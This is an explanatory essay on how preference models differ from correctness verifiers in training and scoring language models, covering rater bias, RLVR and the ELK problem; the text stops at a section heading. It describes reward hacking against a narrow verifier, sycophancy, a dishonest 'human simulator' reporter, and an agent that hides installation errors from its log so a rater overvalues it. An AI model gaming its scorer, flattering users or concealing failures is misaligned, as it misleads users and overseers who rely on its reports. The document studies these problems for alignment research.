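# Preference models and correctness verifiers: how to tell which one you have, and what it costs to confuse them

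## What a preference model predicts and what a correctness verifier checks

People who build language models rely on automatic scorers, programs or models that grade AI answers so that nobody has to read them all. Most scorers are one of two kinds. A preference model, often called a reward model, predicts which of two answers people will prefer. A correctness verifier checks whether an answer is right, for instance by comparing it with a known result, running it as code or checking it as a proof. Either kind can choose the answer a user sees, guide the training of a new model or produce the scores in a results table. Because both return only a number, it is easy to mistake a prediction that people will like an answer for a check that the answer is correct.

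In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used a reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, to score explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment from quantum physics. The plain, correct answer said the cat illustrates superposition because, in a sealed box with a radioactive atom, it counts as both alive and dead until someone looks. This answer scored 4.48. A more polished answer wrongly named entanglement, a different phenomenon, and ended with a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66. Without the closing phrase, the wrong answer differed from the correct one by a single word and scored 4.47. The error therefore lowered the score by 0.01, while the closing phrase raised it by 0.19. A correctness verifier that holds a reference answer (the known correct result, here "superposition") would give the correct answer 1 and both wrong answers 0.

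A single example proves little about how often this happens, and some cases show the opposite. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored several answers to a question asking for the capital of Italy. The bare word "Rome" scored highest, and a false addition such as "Rome, GA" lowered the score. People mostly prefer true answers when they can recognise them, so a score fitted to their choices carries some information about truth, though how much has to be measured.

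### How choices become scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for today's preference models, using Atari games and simulated robots. A contractor watched two video clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, called a tie or declined to compare. One neural network learned a score that accounted for these choices, while another learned to behave in ways that raised the score. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) applied the same scheme to a general assistant. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

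To get from choices to scores, both projects used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are two answers to it, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. If the marks for the cat answers are on this scale, the lead of 0.18 predicts that about 54% of people would choose the polished but wrong answer over the plain, correct one.

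Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 and the model barely changes. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is large. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

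A preference model's loss is computed from a prompt, two answers and a record of which one won. It doesn't include whether either answer was right, so when both are false, training still raises the score of the one that won. The record is also noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Christiano and colleagues built into their model a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The model also gives each answer only one score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the Bradley–Terry approach, since accuracy, tone, safety and thoroughness share a single scale, and a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

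### Scores without a zero

A preference model's score means something only beside the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The reason is visible in the formula. Add any quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and it drops out:

$$\big[r(x,y) + f(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y') + f(x)\big] = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$$

Adding 100 to a preference model's scores for all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss, so two answers that score 3 and 1 could equally well score 103 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states as a lemma that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt induce the same distribution of preferences. If an answer to a physics question scores 4.5 and an answer to a tax question scores 2.0, that is therefore no reason to think the physics answer is more likely to be right, or even more likely to please. A trained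 network does produce a particular offset for each prompt, but comparisons between answers to the same prompt never test it.

A preference model also has no score that marks the border between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Comparisons don't fix where zero falls, so developers choose it. OpenAI's team shifted its scores so that answers written by the labellers averaged zero. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, penalises overlong answers only when their raw score is positive, so the position of zero affects which answers are penalised.

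### A verdict of right or wrong

A correctness verifier is a function $v(x,y)$ that returns 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026) distinguish their verifier, which returns 0 or 1, from their reward model, which returns a real number, and write that "the reward model is only a proxy for the verifier". A 1 means the same thing on every prompt, so one can count 1s across a test set. Some verifiers instead return a probability that the answer is right, which a threshold converts to 0 or 1.

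Someone still has to decide what counts as right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in correctness checks, points out that rewarding a correct final answer is already a choice. If the designer wanted valid reasoning, a solution that reaches the correct number because two mistakes cancel out is a false positive, meaning a wrong solution that the scorer accepts. A false negative is a right answer that the scorer rejects, such as "1/2" when the reference answer is "0.5" and the scorer compares characters.

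The same synthesis gives a compact model of what these errors do. Let $r^*$ be 1 for an answer that is truly right and 0 otherwise, let $\tilde r$ be the verdict, and let $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ be the rates of false positives and false negatives. If errors depend on nothing except $r^*$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

If a verifier has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and right ones 0.8. The gap is 0.7 instead of the 1 a perfect verifier would give, but right answers still earn more. This depends on the errors not clustering on answers of a certain style or form.

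### Target and means

Many accounts classify scorers by how they work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, divides rewards into rule-based ones, where a deterministic program returns the score, and learned ones, where a model trained "on human preferences or labels" does. This division helps in estimating cost, but not in deciding whether a score bears on correctness, because it groups models trained on human preferences with models trained on labels of right and wrong, which have different targets. It is better to classify scorers separately by what they are meant to measure and by whether they are learned models or deterministic programs.

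| Target | Learned | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A model trained on answers labelled right or wrong; a language model that compares an answer with the reference answer | Matching a final number; running unit tests; checking a formal proof |
| Approval | A preference model; a language model that picks the better of two answers | A hand-written rule about length or layout |

The bottom right corner is thinly populated, but the length penalty in *Rufus-Air* belongs there: it is plain code, and it serves readers' taste.

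A learned model in the top left corner counts as a verifier. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) began the modern line of work on such verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, where they trained a language model to estimate the probability that a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. An LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to mark other models' answers, can belong in either row depending on its instructions, and the same underlying model could do both jobs. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replies yes or no on whether the model's answer is correct. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces a well-known prompt in which the judge instead picks the better of two assistants on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy,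 depth, creativity and level of detail.

The loss function doesn't determine which kind of model you have either. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the Bradley–Terry loss to train reward models on pairs in which only one answer traced a Hamiltonian cycle (a closed route that visits every point of a graph once). The labels therefore recorded whether a route was valid, not which answer people preferred. On new graphs, the models ranked the valid route higher at least 98% of the time. Lambert notes that a model trained this way is technically still a Bradley–Terry model. Its training target is correctness, however, so it is a correctness verifier. Its scores still have no fixed zero point. They show which of two routes is better supported, but need further calibration before they can be used to pass or fail a route on its own.

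A scorer's name is poor evidence of what it predicts, because authors use "reward model" and "verifier" interchangeably. Cobbe and colleagues called their model a verifier, but by Lambert's account researchers began in 2022 to call models of that type "outcome reward models", which gave them the same noun as preference models. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) write of "A verifier, either a reward model or an LM prompted as a judge", though they treat each score as a weak vote on correctness and estimate how accurate each scorer is. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trains a model only on which of two plans people preferred, yet says that the method "enables the verifier to adapt" to human preferences.

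### Ranking right above wrong

Suppose a scorer rates five answers to one prompt. The two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the scorer accepts one of the three wrong answers (a false positive rate of 33%) and rejects one of the two right answers (a false negative rate of 50%).

Pairwise accuracy needs no threshold. It is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. Here, the right answer at 0.9 outscores all three wrong answers and the one at 0.4 outscores two, so pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50%. Liu and colleagues use the same calculation for any pair of a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer, so the figure measures correctness only if the chosen answers are the right ones. If they are the ones people liked, it measures how well the scorer predicts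 approval.

The ROC curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 accepts half the right answers and none of the wrong ones. Lowering it to 0.4 accepts all the right answers and a third of the wrong ones. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0.5 for one that ranks at random. It equals the pairwise accuracy over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, which is again 5/6.

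That equality can mislead when the scorer is a preference model. Suppose two prompts each have one right and one wrong answer, scored 10 and 9 on the first prompt and 2 and 1 on the second. Within each prompt, the scorer ranks the right answer higher. But when the four answers are pooled, the right answer at 2 ranks below the wrong answer at 9, so the area falls to 0.75. The drop comes entirely from the offset between prompts, which training did not determine.

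### Picking, training and reporting

Picking means using a scorer to choose among existing answers. The usual method is best-of-N, which samples N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. Of the five answers above, best-of-5 keeps the correct answer, scored 0.9. Only the order of scores within a prompt matters, so it does no harm if the zero point differs between prompts.

Picking an answer can also involve both kinds of scorer. Dughmi and colleagues rank candidates with a reward model, then run a more resource-intensive check on only the most promising ones, stopping when one passes. Their central quantity is $h_x(r)$, the probability that an answer to prompt $x$ with score $r$ will pass the check. A person needs to know this probability before reading a score as a sign of correctness, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Their method assumes only that $h_x$ never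 falls as the score rises. On competitive programming problems with at least one right candidate, the method found a right answer every time, using less than a fifth of the resources of the most efficient fixed plan that did as well.

In training, the scorer's marks change the policy, the language model that produces the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy to score well with a preference model, usually with a brake:

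$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. If the starting model chose between two answers evenly and the trained one picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If the policy hasn't changed, it is 0. This penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the preference model is accurate. The scores' arbitrary zero point is harmless here too, since *Direct Preference Optimization* shows that adding a function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves the best policy unchanged.

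Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on the results of an automatic correctness check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. For example, a policy trained to add two numbers would get the same reward for the right total whether its wording was curt or charming.

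Developers often use both methods on the same model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained a model, R1-Zero, on rule-based rewards alone. R1-Zero learned to reason but mixed languages in its answers. For R1, DeepSeek began with verifiable rewards and added preference-based training in the final stages to improve the prose. R1-Zero is a clear example of the less familiar of the two mistakes, which is to assume that an answer that passes the check has everything people want.

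Any scorer used to train a policy is open to reward hacking, in which the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. A policy trained on the reward model from the cat example could gain 0.19 points by adding a grand closing phrase to a false answer. Executed checks have the same weakness when they cover too little. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) deliberately builds a small example of this. The policy must follow a rule to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, giving a twelve-digit answer made of 1s and 2s, but the verifier checks only the last pair. It never rejects a correct answer, but a random string of twelve 1s and 2s has a one in four chance of passing and a one in 4,096 chance of being correct. A policy can earn full marks by learning to get only the last pair right, which is a sixth of the task. *What Broke & Why* holds that verifiable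 rewards are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal", but here the proxy covers only one of the six pairs.

The missing zero matters most when someone publishes an average score as a measure of how good a model is. *Rufus-Air* tracked its reward-model score on one fixed set of prompts during training, so the offsets cancel when one checkpoint is compared with another, and a rise indicates higher predicted approval. Averages of 4.6 on one set of prompts and 4.1 on another can't be meaningfully compared. A verifier's pass rate can be compared across sets, but it differs from accuracy because the verifier makes errors. With the error rates used earlier, 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a model that is right on 20% of questions passes on 24%, and one that is right on 80% passes on 66%.

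## Finding out what the scorer's labels record

Each label used to train a scorer is a person's decision, which depended on how much time they had, what they knew, and whether they had the correct answer. Reading about how the labelers worked takes little effort and is often enough to tell what the scorer can be good for before anyone runs a test.

A score can fail to reflect correctness because the rater misjudged the answer or because the model mispredicted the rater. Suppose raters pick the right answer in 80% of right-wrong pairs, and the model reproduces the raters' pick in 75%. If these mistakes are independent, neither errs in 60% of pairs (0.80 × 0.75), and both err in 5% (0.20 × 0.25), where the mistakes cancel, so the model ranks the right answer higher in 65% of pairs. More labels from the same raters, or a larger model, can raise the 75%. But a model that matched these raters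 perfectly would still be right in only 80% of pairs, and raising that figure takes labels made with better information.

### Who labelled the answers, and with what help

Labelling tasks that look alike can record different things. For an audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), people with science or engineering degrees compared pairs of answers while able to see the reference answer. Their instructions were to prioritise correctness and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when the answers were otherwise equal. A model trained on such comparisons would therefore be a correctness verifier.

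When there is no reference answer, someone has to establish the facts. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators checked claims from language models' answers and recorded the web page and passage behind each judgement. This cost about $7.50 per claim. Two more people later relabelled 50 of the claims, and all the label sets agreed on whether the claim was factual in 94% of cases. Those two worked from the passages the original annotators had used, so the agreement shows that people read the same evidence alike, but doesn't test whether the original annotators found the right evidence.

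Ordinary preference labelling is much cheaper. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paid participants $1 to compare two answers and justify their choice, which was meant to take three to four minutes. At the same hourly rate, $7.50 would pay for half an hour. The team wanted to know what people prefer, and a few minutes is enough for that. But labellers working this quickly can't be expected to catch an error that takes twenty minutes to find.

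The form that raters fill in also affects the labels. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels proposed by an AI system. When they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Paying the top performers extra made no meaningful difference. The tendency to save effort was weak, but it favours approval wherever objecting takes more work.

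### What an overall mark leaves out

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual errors count in an overall quality mark. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides) for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, straying off topic or stating something false. A separate group gave the same texts an overall mark from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The team then fitted the overall mark $q$ to the errors:

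$$q \approx b - \sum_k w_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the crowdworkers found error $k$ in the text and 0 if they didn't, $b$ is the expected mark of a text with no errors, and $w_k$ is the number of points error $k$ takes off the mark. The method, Lasso regression, sets a weight to zero when including the error improves the fit too little. Six of the ten errors kept a weight. Refusal lowered the mark the most. Factual errors and inconsistency, which here means misrepresenting something in the request, lowered it much less. The other four errors each occurred in under 1% of texts, so their zero weights are weak evidence that they don't affect the mark.

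Some of the low weight on facts may be noise. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on whether a text was a refusal but only 0.64 on whether it was factually wrong, where 1 is perfect agreement. Unreliable marks pull a regression weight towards zero, so the raters may have cared about facts more than the weight suggests but had trouble finding the errors. Either way, a false statement lowers the overall mark only a little, so the practical result is the same for someone who has only that mark.

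Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either cautiously or assertively, then checked 300 texts for each error type themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written normally, but the researchers found fewer, because cautious texts tended to be shorter and to assert less.

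Assertiveness correlated with overall quality marks at 0.68. On its own, this may only mean that good answers sound confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is better evidence, although they concede that those checks were not strictly unbiased.

Reward models have a similar bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached a random confidence score to each answer, so the score carried no information. Reward models still rated answers higher when their stated confidence was high. When the answers that should have lost had the high confidence scores, the models picked those answers much more often.

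### Agreement with the user

Raters can also reward sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated belief even though it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on these descriptions correctly predicted 71.3% of people's choices on unseen pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

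Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, and no single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. These labels therefore modestly favour answers that agree with the user, and they also favour truthful answers, at least as far as GPT-4 could tell which answers were truthful.

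Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict. They assembled 266 misconceptions and prepared three replies to a user who states one of them: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive agreement. They chose the agreeing reply from 4,096 versions, using best-of-N with a preference model, to make it as strong as possible. They scored all three replies with the preference model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2. The agreeing reply beat the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually lost to the explained correction, but won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

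The bare correction is as true as the explained one, so much of the 95% must come from the missing explanation rather than a preference for falsehood. This is somewhat reassuring about the preference model, but not for anyone who uses its scores to judge correctness, because a true answer that is too short can score below a well-argued false one.

Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each explained correction with the reply that agreed with the user. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the mistaken belief, so they had no stake in seeing it confirmed. When they chose wrongly, a well-written false reply had convinced them, and collecting more labels from people in the same position won't remove that kind of mistake.

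These errors also affect which answers the preference model chooses. Given 4,096 replies by a model told to be sycophantic, it still picked a sycophantic one for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge would have done so for about 25% with the same replies. But when the replies came from a model without that instruction, choosing by the same scores reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy measured, so the effect evidently depends on which replies are available.

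In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 openly available models at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every model with further training did. That further training starts with imitation of example answers, before any preference data are used, so preference labels are unlikely to be the whole cause of this behavior. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) add that research on the subject doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers that researchers call sycophantic. An assistant's tendency to give way to its users is therefore weak evidence about what its raters rewarded, and finding that out requires looking at the labels.

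### When the model departs from its raters

A preference model can also learn preferences that people don't share. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers that differed, as nearly as possible, in only one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to tone it down. The team compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both would have any incidental effects of rewriting. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

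For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The team correlated the difference in the feature with which answer won. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model, which clearly favoured the exaggerated answers, and −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavoured them. Overall, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, the rate of disagreement was above 50% on vagueness and jargon but about 15% on list formatting.

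Reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but in different cases, so their choices differed from the majority's on roughly 40% of the pairs. A matching average therefore doesn't show that a model has learned its raters' judgement. Language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for the human participants.

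The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, an answer with list-style structure beat one without it 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. A model can turn a slight preference like that into a strong one, and training a policy on the model's scores can strengthen it further. But the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the people who labelled the training data, and they were less favourable to jargon, so some of the apparent disagreement between model and raters is disagreement between the two groups of raters.

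More data can narrow this gap. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses, the average conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though on sycophancy it rose by about four points. But people can write such pairs only for errors that raters have noticed. The problem also extends beyond these five features. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reversed reward models' rankings with edits that left the substance of the answers unchanged.

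### The case for trusting raters

Raters can do better than these results suggest, and some seem to have rewarded correctness and hardly anything else. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which at least three people marked each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Marks for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, so one accounts for 89% of the variation in the other. The correlation of helpfulness with complexity was 0.18, and with verbosity 0.06.

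The rise in the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is another reason to trust helpfulness ratings as a guide to correctness. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version of the dataset, which used weaker models. Wang and colleagues suggest that once every answer reads well, factual accuracy decides which is more helpful. If so, ratings should track correctness more closely as models improve. A high correlation is also unsurprising, since a competent rater who sees that an answer is wrong will mark it down.

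The important words there are "who sees". Take a pair with one right and one wrong answer, and let $d$ be the probability that the rater detects the error. Assume that a rater who detects it always picks the right answer, and that one who doesn't picks the right answer with probability $s$, going by style and other impressions. Then

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = d + (1-d)\,s$$

With $d = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$, the right answer wins 95% of the time, so the labels are close to correctness labels. If $d$ is 0.2 and the wrong answer sounds more confident, lowering $s$ to 0.3, the right answer wins only 44% of the time. A scorer that reproduced those labels would rank answers less accurately than a coin toss. Time, expertise and reference answers all affect $d$, but the HelpSteer2 correlation does not measure it.

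The correlation between correctness and helpfulness marks can't show how well either one tracks actual correctness, because the correctness mark is itself a rater's judgement. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong, and that raters notice the errors in half of the wrong answers and base both marks entirely on what they notice. The two marks would correlate perfectly, yet 20 of the 80 answers with top marks would be wrong.

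Several details of the dataset make this a practical concern. The same person gave both marks. The correctness scale also covered completeness, so an answer earned the top mark only if it omitted no necessary detail and fully carried out the task, which is much of what makes an answer helpful. The team instructed raters to tick "Not confident/Unsure" when they couldn't verify key information. It filtered out programming prompts because the raters lacked the expertise, and quality control removed about half of all annotations. HelpSteer2 thus shows how raters chosen with care judge answers to questions they can assess, but it doesn't support the same confidence about code or a proof that takes an hour to read.

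There is also direct evidence that a rater's overall impression of a response can affect how factual they judge it to be. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that the same model had written for a different request. These responses were off topic but no more likely to be false, and the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms, yet the crowdworkers marked them as less factual. Marks for quality and correctness can therefore agree because the rater's view of quality influenced the correctness mark. Hosking and colleagues reduced this problem in their regression by having separate groups mark quality and correctness.

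Length may have influenced raters despite the low correlation with verbosity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined cases where HelpSteer2's raters disagreed about which answer was better. Verbosity played a part in 44% of these and errors in 24%. In MultiPref, another preference dataset, the figures were 38% and 14%. Some raters like long answers and others short ones, so their tastes can cancel out in an average while still deciding individual labels. Zhang and colleagues repeat the finding that marks for correctness and quality agree almost perfectly, but note that errors can be hard to detect.

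The argument for trusting raters holds when they can check the answer in the time they have. The main disagreement is over whether better models make this more or less common. Better models make fewer obvious mistakes, which supports Wang and colleagues' optimism, but the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' test became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, which suggests that $d$ falls on the questions where a user most needs the score.

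### Two models that fit the same labels

Even flawless labels cover only what people can judge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain this difficulty with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part predicts what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. A second part, the reporter, has access to the first part's internal workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

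Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" reports what the system has computed about the vault, and the "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answer in every case that people can judge correctly, so their training loss is identical. But if someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera too cleverly for a person to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

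Mistaken labels favour the human simulator, but only if the mistakes are predictable. If people get 2% of 100,000 labels wrong, a reporter that always gives the truth contradicts 2,000 labels, while one that predicts people perfectly contradicts none. If raters err at random, no model can predict the errors, and the truth remains the best guess at the label. The mistakes that Hosking and colleagues found are predictable, because raters missed more errors in assertive text, and a model can easily detect assertive wording.

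Training might find the direct translator anyway, because the system has already worked out what is happening, and reporting it could be simpler than modelling a person's beliefs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu find this plausible, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, later invited proposals, and its *ELK prize results* describe several together with counterexamples. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, since a human simulator would ignore whatever the camera can't show. But a dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a random seed to pick any story that a person would find consistent with the video.

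A preference model is meant to predict human judgement, so labels that record human judgement suit its purpose. They are more of a problem for a model sold as a verifier. If people without reference answers labelled its training examples "correct" or "incorrect", the labels record what those people approved of, although the model is meant to judge correctness. Such a model may be accurate on questions its raters judged accurately. On harder questions, its training gives no reason to expect it to report the truth rather than predict what the raters would have said.

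### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters may also lack information because nobody shows it to them. When an AI agent runs commands or reads web pages, the rater often sees only a log or a final message. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what a model learns from RLHF when raters see only part of what it does.

Let $G(s)$ be the true value to the rater of a sequence of events $s$, and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value that the rater expects after seeing only the visible part. The rater can err in either direction:

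$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ is the underestimation error. A policy's true value $J$ and apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ are averages over everything it does. If each event always looks the same to the rater, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

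Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, each relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it raises both the average overestimation error and the apparent value. It shows overjustification if it lowers both the average underestimation error and the true value, giving up true value to look as good as it is. They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't have the highest apparent value, then the selected policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the optimal one.

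In their worked example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. The agent can let errors appear in the log or add a command that hides them. The rater sees only the log. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped after installing them and that it tried to install CUDA and hid the failure.

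| What happened after the drivers were installed | True value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | Drivers and CUDA | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | Drivers, then an error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers only | −2 |
| Agent stopped | 1 | Drivers only | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. An agent that logs its errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. An agent that hides them is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors, and the rater overestimates it by 1.5 on average, despite judging sensibly from what the log shows. With these values, RLHF stops favoring the agent that hides its errors only when the rater thinks the probability that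 a silent log means a hidden failure is above 5/6.

A more suspicious rater causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best course is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1, but the rater values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values trying to install CUDA with errors logged at −2.5, which is higher than the rater's value for any other option. RLHF therefore selects an attempt that will probably fail, because a logged failure proves to the rater that the agent hid nothing.

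Knowing what the rater believes helps, but it isn't always enough. When Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the learning method, it found the truly best policy in three of four test settings, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case worked through above because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so no number of comparisons is enough to learn how differently the rater values the two. The examples are deliberately tiny and assume that the rater's choices follow a neat formula. Lang and colleagues expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

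### Questions for the documentation

A model card, paper or dataset description should answer most of the following questions. Where it doesn't, it is safer to assume that the labels record approval.

- Who labelled the answers, and could they have done the tasks themselves?
- Did they have a reference answer? If not, could they search, run code or consult sources, and how many minutes did they have for each item?
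- What did the instructions tell them to do when the more accurate answer was also the shorter or plainer one?
- If there is a separate mark for correctness, did different people give it, and does it also cover completeness?
- What could raters do when they weren't sure, and what happened to those items and to disagreements?
- Did raters see everything that affects whether the work is right, including files, commands and error messages, or only the final message?
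- Did a language model produce any of the labels, and what did its instructions ask for?
- Has anyone compared a sample of the labels with answers established independently? Agreement among raters doesn't count, and a scorer's own record of verdicts can't reveal its errors.

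## Measuring a scorer against known answers

If you can't tell from the documentation what a scorer's labels record, you can find out by measuring its pairwise accuracy on answers already known to be right or wrong. Published benchmarks do this on a large scale, but some use people's preferences instead of known answers, and some combine the two in one average. As with training data, you need to know who decided which answer was better, and on what basis.

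### Who decides in six benchmarks

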